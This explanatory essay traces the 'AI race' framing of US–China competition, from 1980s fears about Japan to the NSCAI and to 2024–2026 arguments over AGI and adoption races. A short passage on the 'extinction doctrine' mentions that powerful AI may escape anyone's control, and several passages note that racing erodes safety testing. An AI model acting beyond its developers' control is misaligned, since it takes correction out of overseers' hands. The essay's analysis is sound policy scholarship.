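# The race framing of AI development: its origins, its fit with the evidence and its effects on policy

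## What it means to call AI development a race

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China. Race framing means presenting AI development as a contest that one side must win before another, whatever the prize. A prominent official example is the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprinted much of it with comments as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration then compares this race to the space race and says it is imperative that America and its allies win.

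Calling AI development a race is accurate only if at least two identifiable competitors want the same thing and are each trying to win it. There must also be a finish line, or at least a prize that the others can no longer take once one competitor has it. Finally, a lead must matter, in the sense that whoever is behind loses something they cannot recover by arriving a few months later.

The Plan variously describes the prize as dominance, as having the largest "AI ecosystem" and so setting global standards, and as having the most powerful AI systems in the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not specify a prize. The term "AI race" covers at least four contests: the race to build human-level AI, the race for adoption, commercial rivalry between companies,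 and competition between armed forces. These contests meet the conditions to very different degrees.

### Four contests under one name

The race to AGI comes closest to a race in the ordinary sense. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and in this version of the framing the prize goes to whoever builds it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning in order to attack it, and find four assumptions underneath:

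- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is already racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined end state, which in AI development is gaining the decisive advantage. They say "there is no GDP race", even though countries compete over economic output, because that competition has no such end state.

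The AGI version of the race has a finish line by definition, but the framing is weaker on who is competing and what it means to lead. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, in a passage reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He holds that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between companies with headquarters in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. At least some in the United States want to race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission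 advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, though this advice does not show that the country is racing.

Most of the argument about whether a lead would last concerns recursive self-improvement. If AI systems can do AI research, they produce better systems, which do the research faster, so a head start of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept this as a potential argument for a durable lead but doubt it, because new technologies usually show diminishing returns and because chips, factories and electricity would soon become the limits. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, and think that the part AI coding agents already play in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt that a lead would keep growing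 by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could last just long enough for its holder to use it. Arbel and Tokson more or less concede this, since they say that a state could win lastingly only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission, though they deny that anybody could honestly call this "winning the race".

In the adoption race, the winner is the country whose AI products, chips and standards are most widely used. Much of the Action Plan concerns this contest. Its official summary, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, calls on the United States to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The competitors are easy to name, and a lead plausibly benefits the country that holds it. The defence analyst Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*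 that between 1830 and 1890 output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, both early industrialisers, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. But adoption has no finish line because it is a matter of degree, and one country's use of AI in its hospitals takes nothing away from another's. In the narrower contest over whose chips and standards third countries build on, one side can gain at the other's expense. Even there, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between announcing "dominance" and asking allies to rely on American technology.

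In a commercial race, the competitors are companies rather than countries. In *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis thinks AI competition is largely of this kind. He describes dozens of private firms pursuing profit, and he considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success. One firm could win permanently only if something locked its customers in. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI products (effects that make a service more valuable as more people use it), and they note that the laboratories change places on the leaderboards from month to month. They also acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages will appear, so this is a judgement about the market as it stood in May 2026.

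The policies that follow from calling AI development a race depend on which race the speaker means. The Action Plan supports the spread of American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly because they could become global standards. This makes sense if the race is for adoption. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage has strong reason to keep the parameters of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, secret. The Plan also recommends both exporting American AI to allies and enforcing controls on chip exports more strictly, which a government can do at the same time even though the two policies serve different races.

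### Arms races and the security dilemma

The phrase "AI arms race" best fits competition between armed forces, if it fits anything. An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up weapons in response to each other, with no fixed finish line. A sporting race covers a set distance and ends with a winner, even if everyone ran slowly. In an arms race, each side judges its effort against the other's and aims only to stay ahead, and both can spend enormous sums to end up in the same relative position. Lewis adds that in past arms races one could at least count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead, whereas AI has no equivalent count.

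Scholars define an arms race more strictly than newspapers do. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. Wallace put ordinary growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The rivals must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies, and Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet these conditions.

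American military spending on AI was too small to meet the spending threshold for an arms race. Bloomberg Government identified $5 billion of American military research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Doubling that spending in a single year would have raised the whole budget by less than one per cent. The figure is old, and Scharre warns that AI is hard to pick out of a budget because it is a general-purpose technology. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he still put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition" between military organisations. Other scholars set different thresholds and some set none, so the label could still apply under a looser definition. Counting private investment would make the sums far larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons, so it does little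 to justify the word "arms".

States can make each other less safe without meeting Wallace's test. A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own defence alarm another, which then responds in ways that may leave both worse off. The classic treatment, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), describes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving or worsening its position. The memorandum favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

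Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make them hard to tell apart. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, and that it can be used to strengthen cyber defences as well as break them.

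Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The damage comes from how the rival reacts. In military AI, Scharre worries that rivals will hand decisions to machines because the other side's machines are faster, and that they will put systems into service before testing them properly. His evidence for the second worry is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash killing 19 people. The deadline was about funding and did not involve an enemy, so the case shows that haste reduces testing but not how much haste a rival adds. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has publicly accepted this trade-off. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment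 means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Framing, and what people use it for

A description can influence people even when it is inaccurate, so its influence needs to be examined separately from its accuracy. In Robert Entman's definition, available in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, to frame a subject is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them prominent, in order to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. In the Action Plan, the problem is that America might lose, the cause is regulation that holds back private firms, the moral judgement appears in words like "onerous" and "dangerous", and the remedy is to dismantle barriers. The same technology can be framed differently, and either version could be written without false statements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)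 contrasts this "arms race frame" with a description of AI as a shared challenge that calls for coordinated oversight.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which considerations a message emphasizes. Suppose two groups of voters read the same proposal for compulsory testing of new AI models, but one group first reads a paragraph about Chinese progress in AI and the other first reads one about AI accidents. If the first group likes the proposal less, by more than chance can explain, the difference is a framing effect.

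The opinions discussed here are mostly about safety measures and acceleration. Safety measures are rules or practices that limit, test or slow AI development to reduce harm, such as the safety reporting requirements that President Biden imposed on AI companies and President Trump rescinded. Acceleration means policies to speed up development, such as lighter rules, subsidies and faster permits. A government can pursue both. The Action Plan, which calls for cutting red tape, also has sections on evaluating AI systems and on research into controlling them.

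*Mainframes*, a study of news articles by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes three purposes for which people invoke the race. One is to motivate change. Senator Ted Cruz did this in May 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Another is to explain events, as a 2017 *Wired* headline did by announcing that AI was fuelling a new global arms race. The third is to criticise the framing itself, as Lewis does when he treats the phrase as a symptom of intellectual laziness. These categories can overlap. The first line of the Action Plan is worded as an explanation, but it introduces a list of things the administration wants done. A simple count of the phrase also combines uses by its advocates and its opponents.

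Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the framing could create the race it describes. A government might invest because it believes a race is on, and its rival might take the investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invest too. Each round of investment would then look like proof of a race. This is a security dilemma that begins with rhetoric. They offer it as a possibility and do not measure it, but if they are right, the number of participants depends partly on the framing and can change after someone has checked it.

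### What each kind of evidence can show

Judging whether the race description is accurate requires different evidence from judging whether it affects policy. To assess accuracy, researchers can measure the catch-up lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. This shows how long technical leads have lasted so far, but not whether a short lead could one day be decisive. Chinese policy documents show what officials say they want, but not anything they keep secret. Earlier technology races have known outcomes, but there are few of them, and the answer depends a good deal on which ones are chosen for comparison.

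As evidence of the framing's influence, counts of speeches and articles show how common it is and who uses it. Formal models show what rational rivals would do under stated assumptions, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Surveys record people's answers to a particular wording at a particular time. Respondents asked to choose between safety rules and a lead over China may answer differently from those asked about safety rules alone.

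Records of actual policy fights are the most tempting evidence and the easiest to read too much into. A transcript can show that a senator cited China before voting against a rule, but not whether the senator would have voted the same way without that argument. Only a controlled comparison, in which researchers randomly assign people to different messages and compare their answers, can show that an argument changed someone's mind. Even then, the people studied are usually survey respondents who read a paragraph a few minutes earlier, and a minister or chief executive may not respond the same way.

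## How the framing arose, from the 1980s to 2021

In the early 1980s, Americans feared that Japan would beat them to AI. In the autumn of 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry unveiled plans for a "fifth generation" of computers, and the ten-year project began in 1982. Earlier generations had run on vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips. Fifth-generation machines were to use many processors in parallel and rely on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. According to Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the aim was software that would find out what the user wanted and then do it.

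The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched in 1983. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs its history from interviews and internal papers. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for large advances, and that tight budgets since the mid-1970s had left good researchers underused. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years. His written justification was competition from Japan, which he expected to outspend the United States five to one on AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, knew that Congress would want to see products, so the October 1983 plan promised three: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for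 fighter pilots and a battle-management system for commanders.

Neither man thought Japan was much of a threat. Both had visited and come home convinced that it was far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. Congress was receptive. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, had just published *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the writer Pamela McCorduck, warning that Japan was about to take over an American invention. Other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little", but in April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and recommended giving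 the agency substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. President Reagan signed the programme into law that December.

Such confessions are rare, but Cooper's shows that an official can sell a programme on a race he does not believe in. Many others did believe in it. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, was alarmed enough to write to the presidents of computer companies and start lobbying the Pentagon. It is hard to say how much of the money depended on the alarm about Japan, since Reagan was raising military research budgets anyway. The alarm certainly spread, and *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the American industry consortium MCC, the European ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey programme as responses to the same challenge.

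Neither programme delivered what its founders had promised. The Japanese one ended in June 1992 after spending $400 million. By then, according to a *New York Times* story that Watkins reprints, the computer industry had gone in another direction, and the government was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to the same story, the project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

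Strategic Computing cost just over $1 billion and closed in June 1993 without achieving machine intelligence. DARPA had already cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Some components worked well, notably speech recognition and a program that helped plan military logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the decade, but they credit many programmes and companies, not only Strategic Computing. They also report that even some of its supporters thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach before America mobilised. Japan fell short of its published ambitions.

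### Two uses of the word in the 2010s

Race language returned in the 2010s among people who used it for opposite purposes. Writers on AI safety treated a race as a danger to avoid. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI teams in 2013 and worried that each team would skimp on precautions to finish first. Bostrom returned to this concern in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

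The best-known warning was an open letter about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years and argued that, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare or costly materials. They warned that if one major military power pushed ahead, others could follow easily and an arms race would be close to inevitable. Mass production would then make the weapons cheap, and they would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

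The letter described an arms race in the proper sense. It did not name a leading country or urge anyone to win, because the signatories thought there was still time to stop the race from starting.

Defence officials and politicians were meanwhile using similar language to call for more effort. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel proposed a strategy to keep the American military ahead through advances in AI and related technology. His deputy, Robert Work, later argued that Chinese progress in AI should be a "Sputnik moment" that would shock the United States into a national programme, as the Soviet satellite had done in 1957. Senator Ted Cruz, who in 2025 would call for outracing China, made a version of the argument in November 2016 when he opened a Senate hearing on AI. He said that the United States led the field but might soon lose that position, and that ceding it to China, Russia or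 other governments could gravely harm national security.

A safety researcher and a senator could therefore agree that a race was coming but draw opposite conclusions. A government has reason to heed the researcher's warning and hold back only if it believes its rivals will too. If it doubts this, it may read the same warning as a reason to hurry, which is a drawback of the safety writers' choice of words.

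### 2017

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. It had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 the year before. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the Wuzhen match China's Sputnik moment. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July. Ke Jie's defeat probably affected the plan's reception more than its contents, although many accounts link the two events, because the plan was completed only six weeks after the match, a short time in which to write a national strategy.

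DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's targets for three dates:

| Year | Level to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

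Much of the plan's language is openly competitive. The State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". It observed that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security. The Obama White House, for example, had published a national plan for AI research the previous October. The State Council also wanted military and civilian researchers to share their results, and expected AI to strengthen national defence.

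Other passages fit the race framing less well. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It hoped AI would help with an ageing population, medical care and the environment, and it endorsed open-source sharing. It also set targets for regulation, including the ability to assess and control the safety of AI systems by 2025. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) described a commercial craze already under way, with flashy conferences and every mid-sized technology company apparently eager to show off a self-driving car.

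Americans who took the plan as proof that China meant to compete for the lead were right, but it was weaker evidence for a race to AGI. None of the targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions AGI, and the measurable ones are for the size of industries, which many countries can expand at once. The plan comes closest to describing what was later called an adoption race, and it also contains a good deal of ordinary industrial policy.

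American speakers soon turned the targets into forecasts. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said later in 2017 that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The dates are the State Council's, but Schmidt's claim for 2025 went further than the Council's target, which was world-leading results in only some technologies and applications. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank wrote, in an article that Booz Allen sponsored in *The Atlantic*, that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", and they compared the contest with the space race.

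The most quoted line about the AI race comes from Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead, but this part is rarely quoted with it. Putin described a winner-takes-all prize, which the Chinese plan does not. According to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), his view had become commonplace in the world's capitals within two years, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

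By one account, the claim that China was racing specifically towards AGI also dates from 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

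This resembles Cooper's use of Japan, but the evidence is weaker, because Cooper described his own motives, while here an official is judging someone else's, and *Transformer* got the story second-hand. Altman may have believed what he said. But the public plan of July 2017 set out no such project, so the claim would have needed another source, and at least one person who heard it later discounted it.

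### Company chiefs, investors and a bestseller

Until then, people had mostly used the race to ask for money. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, used it to argue against regulation. He was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Transformer quotes him calling Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". On facial recognition, he said that if the law restricted American innovation too much, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His argument presented a trade-off between asking permission before scanning faces and keeping up with China, though the two are separate matters. The same trade-off recurs in later disputes over American AI rules.

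In June 2018 the British investor Ian Hogarth, who later led the British government's AI safety taskforce, predicted an AI race between states. His essay *AI Nationalism* argued that faster progress in machine learning could make relations between states less stable by affecting the economy, enabling new kinds of warfare and speeding up research on other powerful technologies. He expected governments to respond by backing national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for researchers. Hogarth thought this would probably happen but did not much like it, so his essay is more an explanation of the race than an appeal to win it.

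Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* reached a much wider public that September. Lee, who had run Google's business in China, thought China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States in developing and deploying AI. Fortune (2018) dropped the hedge when it presented this view to its readers, saying that China would become the global leader within a decade and that smaller countries would be forced to side with one power or the other.

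He argued that two shifts favored China. First, the hard research was largely finished, so success now depended on turning known methods into products, and Chinese entrepreneurs excelled at that. Second, once a country had enough competent engineers, the quantity of data mattered more than a few brilliant researchers. China had the most data because its hundreds of millions of internet users did nearly everything through their phones.

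Two months later Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, published the most detailed reply. They praised Lee's account of Chinese business but attacked the reasoning behind his forecast:

- Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, came from many small and medium-sized innovations that were still arriving. Laboratories doing fundamental research, where Lee himself thought the United States was ahead, would therefore keep their advantage.
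- Data is useful mainly for the questions it concerns. Knowing which news stories Chinese readers click on does little for a military. Tencent, the owner of the app WeChat, even struggled to combine data from its own departments.
- Chinese state programmes tend to fall short of their announcements. A semiconductor fund that commentators put at $150 billion had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while the South Korean company Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

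The first point has held up best. The language models of the following years came out of the kind of research that Lee had thought was nearly over, and American laboratories produced the leading ones. The third is a fair warning that plans are not results, as Japan's had shown, though a slow start does not prove that a programme will fail.

Lee had warned against an arms race. In his last chapter he compared AI to early exports of steam engines and light bulbs, from which both sides could gain. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought this came too late in a book with that title, and noted that *The Economist* had summarised the book with the headline "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail". By then a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016.

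### The first critics

The earliest academic critique appeared at about the same time as these popular versions, in a paper that Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented at a conference on AI and ethics in February 2018. It shared the conference's prize for best paper. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals, but they argued that talk of a race could itself do harm. People who think they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and treat others as enemies, even if nobody else is racing. An actual race would strengthen those pressures, and winning it could give one group too much power. They wanted AI researchers to describe the rush to build powerful systems in ways that encourage collaboration. They reasoned about likely effects and left later researchers to test whether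 such descriptions change people's choices.

Others objected mainly to the word "arms". Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the Chinese plan, argued in Defense One (2018) that AI might affect security far more through unemployment and inequality than through weapons. She also called AI a strategic technology and pointed out that the United States still had no strategy for it, so she was hardly arguing for doing less. In 2019 Heather Roff, a scholar of ethics and military technology, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI is a collection of techniques and not a weapon. She thought that states compete over it in many ways at once, and that the language of an arms race could push them towards the conflict it describes. Paul Scharre, in *Killer Apps*, considered hasty deployment a greater danger than falling behind.

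Officials often used the framing these critics opposed. Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, observed that people invoked the Cold War almost daily to describe US relations with China under President Trump, and that statements and national plans from both governments reinforced the zero-sum view.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and its members began work in 2019. Schmidt chaired it and Work was his deputy, so two of the people who had done most to popularise the Chinese challenge led the official inquiry into it. The fifteen members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Others came from research institutes, universities and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. The members knew the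 subject well, and several of their employers sold, or hoped to sell, computing services to the government.

The Commission's interim report of November 2019 prompted Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang to write *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), a short, clear case against the framing. They argued that machine learning is a toolbox that can be used to recognise objects in pictures or compose symphonies, and that nobody had explained what it would mean for a nation to win at it. They thought the fear of China, like earlier fears of the Soviet Union and Japan, reflected American insecurity more than facts about the technology. They also worried that a country that believes it is in an arms race will hesitate to share data and software for work on problems such as pandemics and disaster response.

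Pascal and Hwang also predicted that AI would bring only incremental military improvements for the foreseeable future. That prediction seemed more plausible in 2019 than it does now, but their question about the finish line does not depend on it. They supported competing, and called American leadership "imperative" and investment in military AI worthwhile. They also drew on the Commission's interim report, in which members had suggested talks with China and Russia about AI safety and AI in nuclear command. Pascal and Hwang thought readers had paid too little attention to those pages.

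The main reply to the critics was that China was serious about its stated goals. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international security, wrote *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* in The National Interest to "sound an alarm" over Chinese progress. He thought China might overtake the United States within ten years in applying AI, and that the Communist Party regarded the technology as essential to its survival. Allison wrote that he had worked with a prominent technology leader, whom he did not name. A later version lists Schmidt as co-author.

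The 2017 plan supports much of this reply, since a government that sets a date for becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation is competing. Few of the critics denied this. They disputed whether the competition could have a final winner and whether calling it an arms race would make Americans safer, and evidence of Chinese ambition doesn't settle either question. Allison himself listed the dangers of an unconstrained arms race among the questions that needed answers.

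In its final report of March 2021, the Commission told Congress that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. It also wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, which the 2015 letter had called for, partly because its members doubted that Russia and China would comply with one.

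## How the framing spread and split after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years American officials who had worried about leadership in AI in general began to worry about AGI in particular. According to Transformer, Washington policy circles took up three linked ideas: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Donald Trump's leading AI advisers kept the word "race" when they took office in January 2025, but they used it to mean a race for AI adoption.

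People who think the race is to AGI and people who think it is for adoption both want more power stations, more data centres and an American lead. They disagree most sharply about selling advanced American chips to Chinese companies. In a race to AGI, such sales give the rival what it most needs, whereas in a race for adoption they add to America's market share and take revenue from Chinese chipmakers.

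### The race to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the first theory in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. An unofficial digest, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, reduces it to a short chain:

1. If computing power, spending and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, AGI arrives by about 2027.
2. AGI then does AI research itself, and about a year later the result is superintelligence.
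3. Superintelligence speeds up every branch of science and technology, including weapons research, and so gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

Aschenbrenner defends the last step in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that billions of automated scientists could create a gap that large in one to three years, or perhaps months if progress is sudden enough. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of missile interceptors.

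The Gulf War is good evidence of the advantage a 20-year lead in working weapons gives, but much weaker evidence that a two-year lead in AI would produce such a lead in weapons, since the coalition had spent those decades building the weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down. His argument relies on automated factories to overcome them, or on hacking good enough to disable an enemy's forces without new hardware.

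In 2024 he ranked Chinese models with the second tier of American ones. He wanted to prepare for an all-out Chinese AGI effort, though he did not claim to know that one existed. He thought China could catch up by building power plants faster and by stealing algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. His most urgent demand was for better security, because a laboratory cannot keep a lead if its results leak, however fast it works.

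His argument also joined two uses of race language that had been separate in the 2010s. He agreed with the safety writers that a close race is dangerous, and concluded that America should make it less close by pulling ahead. With a two-year lead, but not a two-month one, it could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control. He thought a treaty would be too easy to break, and wanted to offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. But if China speeds up in response, the margin for safety is no larger.

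Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, proposed a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay is mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and the economy, but it also sets out an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the stronger position. He credited the strategy to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

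Amodei wanted a lead mainly because he feared what authoritarian governments would do with the technology. His argument did not depend on a sudden leap in capability. In a footnote, he said he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would limit it. His strategy also includes some of the adoption race, since the coalition wins supporters by spreading its AI.

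Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that the winner can control what it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls their view the "dominance doctrine" and contrasts it with an "extinction doctrine", whose holders expect similarly rapid progress but doubt that anyone will control the result. If they are right, the winner gains nothing by being first. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". Aschenbrenner and Amodei take loss of control seriously and argue that a lead would give the leader time to prevent it. This is a reason to want a lead, but it does not show that the time would be enough.

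Anthropic made a similar claim to investors in a pitch deck quoted in *The three main doctrines*, predicting that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That lead is much smaller than the one Anthropic had predicted, but the prediction was about later models and has not clearly failed yet.

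Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) suggests that fear of losing to China had reached the top of the government by the end of President Biden's term. It reports that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that officials calculated each move to stop China from getting there first. The line "Nothing else matters, they basically said" paraphrases unnamed officials, who had also talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs.

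Jake Sullivan, the departing national security adviser, said on the record that he wanted America to keep its lead and that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. In a later television interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US*, he described a possible future in which the winner would not take quite everything but would "take a heck of a lot". Even in that case, he wanted safety talks with China alongside investment in computing power.

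Sullivan also told Axios that the investor Marc Andreessen had argued to him that a national security adviser should care whether AI applications around the world ran on "American rails" or another country's. Sullivan thought the argument was fair, and the next administration built much of its AI policy around it.

### The adoption race

David Sacks, the technology investor whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defined victory in the adoption race in two ways. In June 2025 he told an audience in Washington that America had to out-innovate its rivals, build the most infrastructure and gather the largest set of partners, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. If American technology made up, say, 80 per cent of the world's computing power for AI in five years, he said, "That means that we won." The Washington Examiner's *White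 House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reported that at a later event in Pittsburgh he instead defined victory as American companies having 80 per cent of the AI market, and failure as the Chinese company Huawei having that share.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said that September that "the metric is market share". He suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, but Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) pointed out that this would be difficult, especially for Chinese systems. Which country is ahead also depends on the measure. If a bank in Brazil runs a Chinese model on American chips, America is winning by computing power and China by models. The 80 per cent figure is also arbitrary, and a country that reaches it can fall below it again.

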